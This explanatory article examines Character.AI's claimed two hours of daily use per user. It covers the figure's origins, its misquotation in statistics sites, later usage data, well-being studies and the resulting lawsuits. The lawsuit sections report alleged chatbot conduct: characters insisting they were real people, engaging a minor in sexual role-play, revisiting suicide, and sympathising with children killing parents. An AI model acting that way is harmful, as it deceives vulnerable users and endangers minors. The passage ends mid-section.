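# Character.AI's reported two hours of daily use per user

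## What Character.AI offered and where the two-hour figure came from

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people converse with artificial characters. Some of the characters imitate celebrities, historical figures or fictional heroes, and users invent others. It is a companion chatbot, a conversational AI program that people use for company, role-play or emotional support more than for tasks. In 2023 its maker, Character Technologies, said that users spent an average of two hours a day on it. The figure later appeared in market statistics and in testimony to the US Senate, often alongside a count of 20 million monthly users. People still cited it in 2026, the year the company filed for bankruptcy.

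### The company and its founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in November 2021, after leaving Google. Shazeer had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. These are programs that have learned from a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text they receive. De Freitas had created a chatbot called Meena at Google and then led the work on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Curry (2024) writes in *character.ai Revenue and Usage Statistics (2024)* that the two left because Google had failed to launch chatbots to the wider public.

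They opened a public test version in September 2022. iPhone and Android apps followed on 24 May 2023, and people downloaded them more than two million times in the first week, according to Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023). The basic service was free. In May 2023, the company introduced a $9.99 monthly subscription that let users skip the queue at busy times. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, put the usual wait for free users at one to two minutes.

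In August 2024, Character Technologies granted Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology, and both founders rejoined Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, Reuters). In *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau put the deal at $2.7 billion.

### How a chat works

A user creates a character by describing it and writing a greeting, which opens every chat. The user can also add sample dialogue, which sets how the character speaks, according to Contrary Research. The user can then publish the character for anyone to talk to. SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI personalized chatbot service raises $150M at $1B valuation* (2023) mentions Abraham Lincoln and the television character Walter White among the early characters made this way.

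When a user sends a message, the software passes the character's description, the sample dialogue and the recent conversation to the language model as text. The model generates a likely continuation, which is a reply in the character's manner. The software shows the reply, waits for the user's answer, adds both to the text and runs the model again. The same model can play Socrates or an English teacher because only the text it receives differs. Unlike a film or a search query, a role-play has no built-in end and continues for as long as the user keeps writing.

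Several features make it easier to keep chatting. Users who dislike a reply can generate another and continue from the version they prefer. Users who get bored with a character can switch to one of many others. Users had made 2.7 million characters by March 2023, more than 10 million by May according to Fortune (2023), and 18 million by October. A few were very popular. In January 2024 The Decoder reported that one, based on the video-game character Raiden Shogun, had received 282 million messages.

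Memory gives people a reason to come back to the same character. A language model has no record of past conversations unless the software supplies one. When Amazon added Character.AI to its Alexa voice assistant in 2023, it promised that the characters would remember users' conversations and adapt to their preferences, according to VentureBeat. A later tool, Lorebook, lets creators attach places and backstories that carry over between chats. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the tool to 2026.

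In October 2023 Character Technologies also introduced group chats with up to five characters and five people, at first for subscribers only. It released a set of voice tools in March 2024 and free voice calls in June, as Digital Trends (2024) reported. The company counted more than 20 million calls from over 3 million people during the early rollout, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ. (This figure is unrelated to the 20 million users discussed below.) By 2025 PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* listed voice calls among the features that subscribers paid for.

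Character Technologies first gave the two-hour figure in March 2023, before it had a mobile app, group chats or voice calls, so the figure described typed conversation on a website. Quartz reported later that year that the company partly attributed the figure to people interacting with different characters, which it considered more engaging than passively scrolling a site. That is plausible, and the size of the character library fits it, but the company offered no comparison to test it, such as between people who talked to many characters and people who kept to one. Variety also can't explain the average until it is clear whose time was counted.

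### The March 2023 announcement

The earliest statement of the figure dates from 23 March 2023, when Character Technologies announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hu and Tong (2023) reported the news for Reuters in *AI chatbot Character.AI, with no revenue, raises $150 million*. The company had 22 employees, a valuation of $1 billion and no revenue. It could point to 100 million visits to its site each month, and an average of more than two hours a day on the site among "the users who sent a message".

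The two-hour average counts only users who sent a message, so it does not show how long an ordinary visitor stayed. Suppose 100 people open the site. Forty start a chat and stay two hours, and the other sixty look around for a minute and leave. The average is 120 minutes for those who sent a message and just under 49 for all visitors. Leaving out people who never wrote anything is a reasonable way to measure how long people who chat spend on the site. The numbers in this example are invented, because Hu and Tong did not report what share of visitors sent a message. They also did not report whether the average covered only the days on which a person used the site.

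The condition about sending a message disappeared almost at once. On the day of the announcement, Sarah Wang (2023) wrote in *Investing in Character.AI*, on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, that "millions of users" spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. Wang was joining the company's board, and her essay praised the company's model for a conversational empathy that "captures and holds the consumer's attention", so long use was part of the case for the investment. In its standard notice at the foot of the page, the firm says it has not independently verified information from the companies it funds. Built In's *Character.AI Pulls in $150M for Smart Chatbot Companions*, also from March 2023, gave the same two hours a day for "users" in general.

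Another outlet, Tech Newsday, kept the condition but misread it. Its article on the app's launch, *Character.ai records two million downloads in first week*, said that engagement rose significantly after users sent their first message, with average time on the site reaching two hours. The condition only determines which users are counted, but the article treated the longer time as an effect of sending a message. People who write to a chatbot may well stay longer simply because they came intending to talk. Tech Newsday also gave an average visit of 29 minutes, which need not conflict with two hours a day, since one person can visit several times.

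Axios reported in June 2023 that Character.AI's website had been ahead of ChatGPT in average user time since February, according to estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb. This is some outside evidence that people spent an unusually long time on Character.AI for a chatbot, but it does not confirm the two-hour figure.

### The Quartz article of October 2023

Most later repetitions of the figure trace back to an article that Quartz published in October 2023, when group chat came out. The article attributed the number to the company, using the verb "claims" in its headline, and gave the average as two hours a day "as of August". But it did not say that the average covered only users who sent a message, and it described the time as spent with the chatbots, whereas the Reuters report in March had said time on the site. It is unclear whether the company made a new calculation in August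 or repeated the one from spring. If it was new, the number of users included may also have changed, because millions of people had installed the app by then.

In the same article, Quartz cited Similarweb for a figure of 4 million monthly active users, meaning the different people or accounts that use a service at least once in a month. That looks very low for a service with close to 200 million visits a month. Quartz was probably rounding Similarweb's estimate of 4.2 million for July 2023, which covered only people using the app in the United States. If so, the figure leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone who used only the website. Curry, drawing partly on company data, later gave a figure of 15 million users for August 2023.

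The best-known source for the two-hour claim gave an average for an undefined group of users next to a count that probably described a different and much smaller group.

### Twenty million users

The larger number now cited with the two-hour figure came a few months later. In early 2024, DemandSage's *Character AI Statistics 2024*, a page on a website that compiles business statistics, gave Character.AI over 20 million users and credited the number to *Forbes*. It described them as the people who had signed up since the launch in September 2022. That total can only grow, and it includes people who tried the service once and never returned, so it is a poor guide to how many use it in a given month.

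It is not clear who first described the 20 million as monthly users. Curry listed 20 million users for January 2024 and 28 million for that August, calling them "active" without giving a period. Sacra, which researches private companies, dates the 20 million monthly active users to early 2024, whereas PYMNTS dates them to February 2025. Both could be right, since DemandSage describes a peak of 28 million monthly users in mid-2024 followed by a decline, and the total may have passed 20 million while rising and again while falling. Or writers may have kept reusing one round number. The safest statement is that 20 million began to circulate in early 2024 as a count of sign-ups, and that by 2025 business publications were reporting it as a count of monthly users.

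### How the two numbers came together

Much of the pairing of the two-hour figure with user counts came from statistics websites. In early 2024, DemandSage gave the two-hour figure without a date or any indication of which users it covered. By 2026, it had changed the 20 million sign-ups to 20 million monthly active users and credited the two hours to Quartz and Similarweb, again with no date. Readers would take both numbers as current, although the two-hour figure was by then more than two years old. Other figures on the page were also out of date. Both versions gave the app 4.42 million monthly users in the United States, while the ChatGPT figure beside it rose from 6 million to 37 million.

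Curry was more careful than most and noted that the company had not defined an active user. The March 2023 Reuters report had loosely defined one as someone who sends a message, but Curry cited Quartz, which had left that definition out.

The two-hour daily average should not be multiplied by the 20 million monthly users. That count includes people who opened the app only once in a month, and nobody at the company had said that they averaged two hours a day. Far fewer people used the app daily. In January 2024 the company put daily visitors at about 3.5 million, according to The Decoder. BloggersIdeas' *Character AI Statistics 2026* confuses the two groups. It lists 20 million monthly users spending a total of 2 billion minutes a month, and equates this with about two hours per user daily. That total is actually 100 minutes per user for the whole month, or a little over three minutes a day.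 If 20 million people spent two hours every day, the monthly total would be about 72 billion minutes.

The old figure remained in use even though newer measurements of daily time were available by then. These measurements differed. Sacra's profile gave 75 minutes, The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* attributed a figure of 80 minutes to the chief executive, and the analytics firm Apptopia estimated almost two and a half hours among app users.

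People arguing for restrictions on the service also used both numbers. Camille Carlton gave the figure of over 20 million monthly active users in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, an explainer for the campaign group Center for Humane Technology. In September, Megan Garcia (2025), who was suing the company over the death of her son, told a US Senate committee that users spent more than two hours a day on Character.AI, a figure she took from public reporting. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) used the 20 million figure in a January 2026 complaint against the company, and added that over 180 million people visited the website each month. The 180 million almost certainly counts visits rather than people, since DemandSage's table, which draws on Similarweb, shows between 177 and 194 million visits a month for the period. Twenty million people could make that many visits by using the site about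 nine times a month each.

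## What the usage figures show and do not show

From 2024 on, analytics firms and the company's new chief executive gave other figures for the time people spent on Character.AI. Most fall between 70 and 95 minutes a day, well below the 2023 figure of two hours, but one is higher. The figures cover different groups of users, and some measure a single visit instead of a whole day.

### Later measurements

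Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with characters, according to The Decoder. The figure probably comes from his August interview with the *Financial Times*, because The Decoder's article includes other details from that interview that also appear in PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'*. In November, TIME reported an average of 70 to 80 minutes among more than 6 million daily active users (people who use the service on a given day). This is the most useful of the company's figures because the average and the number of users describe the same group.

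The analytics firms Sensor Tower and Apptopia each estimated time spent in the mobile app. China Daily (2024), relaying a *Washington Post* report, cited Sensor Tower's data from iPhones and Android phones. Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (July 2025) gave a higher estimate. Superhuman's *The AI app taking over the internet* cited Similarweb for time per visit, and TAO Daily's *Dippy AI is the best AI companion app per Semrush* cited Semrush, another web-traffic firm.

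| Date | Average time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 2 hours a day | Website users who sent a message | The company, in Hu and Tong |
| September 2024 | 93 minutes a day | App users | Sensor Tower, in China Daily |
| July 2025 | Almost 2.5 hours a day | App users | Apptopia |
| August 2025 | 80 minutes a day | Users, not defined | Anand, in The Decoder |
| November 2025 | 70 to 80 minutes a day | Daily active users | The company, in TIME |
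| 2023 | 29 minutes | One visit | Tech Newsday |
| Undated | 34 minutes | One visit | Similarweb, in Superhuman |
| Undated | About 16 minutes | One session | Semrush, in TAO Daily |

The two app estimates are almost an hour apart. They were made ten months apart, and the firms may count time differently, for example when the app is open but nobody is typing. Apptopia's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anand's figure from the same summer. Suppose half of the people using Character.AI on a given day used the app, for an average of 150 minutes. For the overall average to be 80 minutes, the other half would have spent an average of only 10 minutes on the website, which is less than one visit by any of the estimates above. The two figures are easier to reconcile if app users were a small minority. Apptopia counted about 8 million monthly app users, compared with the company's figure of 20 million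 for the whole service.

How Character.AI compares with social media depends on the source. The Decoder compared Character.AI's 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. In Sensor Tower's data, Character.AI was 18 minutes ahead of TikTok, which puts TikTok at 75 minutes. The two TikTok averages differ by 20 minutes, enough to change which app comes first. Character.AI's lead over ChatGPT is much clearer. Its average was nearly eight times ChatGPT's in Sensor Tower's data, and its visits were about eight times as long in Similarweb's, at 34 minutes against 4.

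Character.AI's reported use is also high for a companion service. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found an average of 3.5 minutes per session in a scan of 110 such services. Someone at OpenCharacter, a smaller rival, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the service's average user spends about 30 minutes a day on it.

### Checking the averages against the total

If 20 million people each used Character.AI for two hours a day, they would spend 72 billion minutes a month on it. Nobody has reported a total anywhere near that. The daily figures from November 2025, 6 million people at 70 to 80 minutes a day, give a more realistic total of 12.6 to 14.4 billion minutes a month.

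That is still six or seven times the 2 billion total minutes a month that BloggersIdeas listed for 2025. That total would cover only about 830,000 daily users at 80 minutes each, or 6 million at about 11 minutes each.

Confusing daily with monthly users can't explain this gap, because the calculation already uses daily users. Timing can't explain much of it either, unless use of the service grew about sevenfold during 2025. The totals may count different activities, but that could explain the gap only if users spent about six of every seven minutes on something other than chatting. BloggersIdeas described its 2 billion as minutes spent "chatting", while TIME wrote of time on the platform. In August 2025 the company added a social feed where users post and browse images, videos and excerpts from chats, according to SlashGear's *How Is A Social Media Feed Going To Enhance Character.AI?*. However,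 The Decoder described Anand's 80 minutes as chatting too.

Web traffic also suggests a larger total. Roughly 180 million visits a month would add up to 2.9 billion minutes even at Semrush's shorter session length of 16 minutes, and to 6.1 billion at Similarweb's 34 minutes. Neither total includes use of the app.

The company's computing load offers another check. In June 2024 its engineers wrote in *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* that they handled more than 20,000 inference queries per second, about 20% of Google Search's volume. An inference query is a request for the language model to generate text. The comparison with Google says little about the number of people, since a chat with 50 replies needs at least 50 queries and a web search may need only one. But the rate does allow a rough test. Over a 30-day month, 20,000 queries a second come to about 52 billion:

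- If people spent 2 billion minutes on the service, it handled 26 queries for every minute of use, or one every 2.3 seconds.
- At 13.5 billion minutes, the middle of the range from the November figures, it handled about four a minute.
- At 72 billion minutes, it handled fewer than one a minute.

Nobody can read and answer 26 replies a minute. One message may set off several queries, for instance when a user asks for alternative replies, and 20,000 queries a second may have been a busy-hour rate. There may also have been more users in mid-2024 than in 2025, but these factors would have to explain a very large difference. ZenML, which collects case studies of AI systems, gives a higher rate of over 30,000 messages a second. The query volume therefore fits the November figures much better than 2 billion minutes. It doesn't rule out 72 billion minutes, but that total requires every monthly user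 to come back every day.

### What an average leaves out

Two groups of users can have the same average and very different habits. Ten people average 80 minutes a day on a service if each spends 80 minutes, but also if eight spend half an hour and the other two spend four hours and 40 minutes. Someone worried about excessive use would want to know about those two, but cannot tell from the average whether such users exist.

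The share of users above a given number of minutes would be more informative. Apptopia published such a breakdown for ChatGPT, where 10% of users spent at least 30 minutes a day in June 2025, up from 3% a year earlier. The nearest public equivalent for Character.AI comes from a survey of 1,131 adult users in the United States. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked them how much time they had spent chatting per day over the past week. Participants chose from six bands, numbered from 1 (less than 10 minutes) to 6 (more than three hours). The average answer was 2.75, between the bands for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes.

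This is far below two hours, although everyone in the survey had used Character.AI for over a month and about half had used it for more than a year. Part of the difference may be that respondents were asked for an average over a whole week, including days without any use, while an average for daily active users leaves those days out. A person who chats for 80 minutes on three days of the week averages only 34 minutes a day. The answer bands also don't separate out the heaviest users, since someone who chats for ten hours gives the same answer as someone who chats for a little over three. Respondents may also misjudge how much time they spend chatting.

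None of these figures is specific to minors. The Decoder's headline applied the 80 minutes to "young people", but Anand was describing users in general. According to PYMNTS, about half of the monthly users belonged to Generation Z or Generation Alpha, which it defined as people born after 1997. Many of them were adults by 2025. The company has published no breakdown of time by age, and passages on usage are blacked out in the public version of Kentucky's complaint against it.

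An average for Character.AI users of all ages could be too high or too low for teenagers, because time spent online can vary widely with age. *From apps to AI search*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reported that children aged 8 and 9 spent about two hours a day online, while those aged 13 and 14 spent four.

Surveys of American teenagers give some idea of how often they use chatbots, but not for how long. Common Sense Media, a children's media advocacy group, published Robb and Mann's survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, in 2025. According to a summary on the forum Product Hunt, *Is interacting with AI characters becoming the norm for you?*, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% were regular users. Only 13% chatted with one daily. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that about three in ten used chatbots every day, but that figure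 includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Both surveys suggest that a minority of teenagers account for most of the daily use.

Time is also a poor measure of dependence. One person may spend two hours writing a fantasy story and not miss it the next day, while another chats for 20 minutes and feels unable to stop. People's reasons for using the service also overlap. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% described their relationship with chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants donated, 80.3% involved emotional or social support and 68% involved romantic role-play.

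### Studies of heavy use and well-being

Zhang and colleagues also compared participants' use with their well-being, which they measured with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and social support. Their measure of intensity was broader than time spent. It combined daily time with six other answers, including how many chatbots a person felt at ease with and whether chatting had become part of a daily routine.

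More intensive users reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), while people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). Each coefficient is the difference in well-being that goes with that measure when the other measures in the model stay the same. Among people with other main reasons, higher intensity again went with higher well-being (0.30). Among companionship users, an additional term of −0.31 brought that coefficient close to zero, so the most intensive users reported about the same well-being as the least intensive. This difference between the groups was statistically significant only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason, and not when they identified companionship from participants' descriptions or chats.

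A survey at one point in time can't establish what caused what. Using chatbots for company might make people less happy, or people might turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which makes the second explanation plausible.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. Intensive use tended to last. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average at the start were about 0.43 standard deviations above it a year later, other things being equal, and they were more likely to still be using the service.

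Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, and only a small indirect one (−0.03 standard deviations) through continued intensive use. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey tended to spend less time with others in person (−0.17), and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. The researchers take this as evidence that chatbots displace human company.

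The order of events is uncertain, however, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured later use and well-being. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. The sample also shrank by 63%, and the more intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can't fully replace the missing answers.

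Apptopia found that Netflix users averaged about 50 minutes a day on Netflix before they downloaded Character.AI and about 30 minutes two months afterwards. The firm gave no figures for similar people who had not downloaded the app, so it is unclear how much of the drop would have happened anyway. If the app did cause the drop, some of the time on Character.AI replaced watching television rather than time with friends.

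Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, but only for what the researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation. It also may not apply to Character.AI, because ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a role-play service.

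Other research has found benefits. Contrary Research cites six studies from 2024 in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. Many users in the 2025 Character.AI survey also described emotional support, better moods and less loneliness, while others mentioned excessive use and withdrawal from people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) notes that users' own accounts can suffer from faulty memory and miss long-term effects. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening even if months of such evenings leave less time for friends. Testing this would require a long trial that randomly assigns some heavy users to cut back.

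## How time spent on the app entered the lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing her, calls it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Long use of the app was central to Garcia's account, which she based on her son's behaviour rather than on the two-hour average.

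### Garcia's account of her son's death

Setzer began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother sued the company, its founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), Garcia alleges that the company made its characters seem human so that people would use them for longer. The app shows three dots before a reply, as messaging apps do while a person is typing. Characters stammer and write "Uhm", and many insist that they are real people when a user asks. Garcia lists alternatives, such as chatbots that don't call themselves "I" or tell stories about a life they never had. She also suggests that the company wanted longer conversations because they gave it more data for training its models. She estimates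 that the service cost $30 million a month to run, while its roughly 139,000 subscribers would have brought in only about $1.4 million.

Garcia says this design led her son to become attached to the characters. He talked mostly to those based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her and felt he had fallen in love. Garcia alleges that he was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real, and that characters engaged him in sexual role-play even though he had mentioned his age in chats.

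He then found it hard to stop. When his parents took his phone away, he tried to sneak it back or looked for an old device to use. Once he borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and opened a new account on it. In late 2023 he started paying for the monthly subscription with a card meant mainly for school snacks.

Meanwhile his health and schoolwork got worse. By May or June 2023 he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit a school basketball team. He couldn't wake up in the morning, and the school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Garcia blames a lack of sleep caused by his use of the app, which she says deepened his depression. A therapist who saw him five times in November and December diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and advised him to spend less time on social media, but did not know that he used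 Character.AI.

On 23 February 2024, after the teenager got into trouble at school, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the Daenerys character shortly before he died. One of Garcia's lawyers said the teenager would still be alive if he had not used the service, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*.

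School and medical records could confirm the lateness and the diagnosis in Garcia's account, and the journal is direct evidence of attachment, but it is harder to show that the app caused her son's decline. A boy who is becoming depressed may sleep badly, leave his team and turn to a chatbot for company, so the depression could have led to the app use, which is also possible in the surveys of heavy use. Garcia says the changes came only after he began using the app, which supports her case, but they came within weeks, at an age when much else can change too.

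Garcia's case was about what the characters wrote to her son as well as how long he used the app. She says that a character kept returning to the subject of suicide after he had raised it, which could do damage even in a short conversation.

### Why the average was not the evidence

Garcia alleged that the company encouraged minors to spend "hours per day" talking to its characters. She repeated this in an amended complaint in November 2024, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. But her account of her son's decline does not give his daily time on the app or use the two-hour average. She cited the Reuters report in which that average first appeared, but only for the company's fundraising. Separately, her side tested the app for about two hours, which she called a tiny amount compared with the "long hours" that children spend on it.

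The two-hour average would have added little, because it described users who sent a message in early 2023. A court would need to know how long Garcia's son used the app, at what times of day, and whether his use grew before or after his health declined. The company's records of his accounts could help answer those questions, but the public has not seen them, and Garcia has seen only part of what he wrote. She told the Senate in 2025 that her lawyers had reviewed his last messages but that she could not, because the company treated them as confidential trade secrets.

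### The legal claims and the free-speech defence

Garcia made several legal claims, which required her to prove different things. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Negligence requires a failure to take such care. A deceptive-practices claim concerns conduct that misleads consumers, and a wrongful-death claim seeks compensation for a death caused by someone else's wrongful conduct.

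The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all of these claims, because the characters' messages are speech that users have a right to receive. They compared the characters to those in video games, which the US Supreme Court has recognised as protected expression. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) described the issue as new to the court. The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service and not a product, which would have defeated the product-liability claims whatever the court decided about speech.

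Judge Anne Conway ruled on these arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit early. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims proceed:

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Result |
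|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings | Proceeded, for defects in the app itself |
| Negligence | The company released the app despite a foreseeable risk of harm | Proceeded |
| Negligence based on breaking a law | Sexual chats with a minor violated a Florida statute | Proceeded |
| Deceptive practices | Characters passed themselves off as real people | Proceeded |
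| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited unfairly from her son's fees and data | Proceeded |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' conduct caused her son's death | Proceeded |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

Conway dismissed the emotional-distress claim because the alleged conduct did not meet Florida's high standard for outrageousness. In any case, the conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother, Garcia, who was not present for it. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it supplied technology for the app and knowingly helped bring a defective product to the public.

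For product liability, Conway distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it. Courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, so Garcia could bring product claims over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the content of conversations. Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any idea it conveyed.

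The distinction between the app's design and the chatbot's words matters for claims about time spent on the app. A missing limit on night-time use would be a design feature, while the appeal of an affectionate reply lies mostly in its words. The chatbot's human mannerisms are harder to classify, because an "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text. A trial might have had to settle how much of Setzer's use came from the design and how much from the words.

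In her ruling, Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is speech. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots to other media without explaining why words put together by a language model express anything. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI tool. Tech Justice Law goes further than the judge did when it presents her as having concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

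The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected to the ruling. In its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls the judge's analysis cursory and argues that the law should protect AI output like expression made with any other tool. It wanted a higher court to decide the question immediately, since an ordinary appeal might be years away. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, also supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

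FIRE reasonably argues that people use chatbots to write stories and exchange ideas, and that denying protection to the output could affect much more than this case. But protecting the output would not necessarily protect every feature around it. A court could treat a character's lines as speech and still ask whether the company should have checked a user's age.

Conway's order is not evidence for the allegations, because she assumed they were true. When she wrote in her background section that Setzer "became addicted to the app" within a couple of months, she was summarising Garcia's allegation, not making a finding. No witness had testified about it at trial, and the defendants had not yet had the chance to contest it with evidence.

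### Time in the later cases

Two Texas families sued in December 2024, before Conway's ruling. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) used much the same legal theories as Garcia's. It alleged that when a 17-year-old complained to a chatbot about his parents' limits on his screen time, the chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Garcia had described a boy who kept getting around his parents' limits, while the Texas families alleged more directly that a chatbot had encouraged hostility towards parents for setting them. A court testing that claim would look mainly at the conversation and what the boy did afterwards, and less at his total hours.

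In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023, sued in federal court in Colorado. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's later summary of the case, Peralta had formed a bond with a character called Hero and became more distant from friends and family after she started using the app. She had told Hero that she planned to end her life. As in Garcia's case, the alleged harm came partly from time with chatbots replacing time with people and partly from the conversations themselves. The summary does not include a figure for her daily use.

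Other families sued in Colorado and New York the same week, alleging that the app had exposed their children to sexual content. A California couple had already made similar claims about a general assistant in August, when they sued OpenAI over their son's death, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

Garcia cited the two-hour average to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 as background, not as a measure of her son's use. She also told the senators that the company had designed its chatbots to encourage long conversations and to be available at all times. She asked for safety testing, procedures for users in crisis, a ban on romantic chatbot messages to children, and age assurance (checks that go beyond asking for a birth date). She did not ask for a limit on hours.

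Another mother suing the company described her son's psychiatric hospitalisations in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). By then he was living in a residential treatment centre and needed constant monitoring. Both women gave first-hand accounts of what had happened to their families, but such a hearing does not test what caused it.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, ordered Character Technologies and six other companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies made money from user engagement, how they tested for harm before and after release, and how they enforced age restrictions. The question about making money bears on the motive Garcia had alleged, because it concerns what a company gains when people stay longer. The orders sought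 information for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and those of families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not publish the terms. The agreements meant no jury would decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death, or what part his long use had played. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements don't show whether the families were right about causation.

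Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January, becoming the first state to do so. Unlike the families' cases, Kentucky's rests mainly on consumer protection and privacy law. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the app's safety and collected children's data unfairly. It does not have to prove that the app caused a particular death. It wants a court order to stop these practices, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

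In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General wrote that users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month with chatbots, crediting the figure to the magazine *Fast Company*. The complaint does not include the two-hour average. Kentucky's case doesn't depend on the monthly total, which BloggersIdeas also listed and which is far below what Character.AI's own daily averages imply.

The company probably has much better figures. Kentucky alleges that the company tracks use by age group, including users who say they are under 13, and stores data on individual sessions. The state's lawyers had obtained confidential documents from the company and blacked out parts of the public complaint, including most of a paragraph that begins "As of March 2025".

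State attorneys general, citing Kentucky's complaint, have since given figures for that month that may come from the hidden passage. They count 21.6 million US accounts, including 2.1 million (just under 10%) with a declared age under 18. These are accounts, not active users, and one person can have several; Setzer used at least two usernames. The number of minors could also be higher than the declared ages suggest, since Kentucky alleges that the app accepted whatever birth date a user entered until late 2025. The figures also don't show how long the account holders spent chatting.

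Character Technologies has disputed the accusation that it neglected safety. In December 2025 it told the TV programme *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", a statement that Kentucky quoted and called deceptive. By then the company had announced several safety measures, the first on the day Garcia sued. Kentucky argues that these came late and were easy to get around.

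Kentucky's allegations remain unproven, and the company's bankruptcy in October 2026 has complicated the case. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for states enforcing consumer protection and similar laws. Kentucky can therefore generally continue to seek a judgment and a court order. But to collect any money from the company, it would have to go through the bankruptcy process with other creditors.

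## How the company limited use by minors, and its bankruptcy

Between October 2024 and November 2025, Character Technologies went from telling users how long they had been chatting to barring minors from open-ended chat, meaning conversation with a character that doesn't follow a script or a fixed set of choices. Less than a year later, the company filed for bankruptcy. The court papers contain the latest figures for users and their time on the service, and the company's explanation for its losses.

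### From reminders to a ban

Most of the company's measures left users free to chat for as long as they liked.

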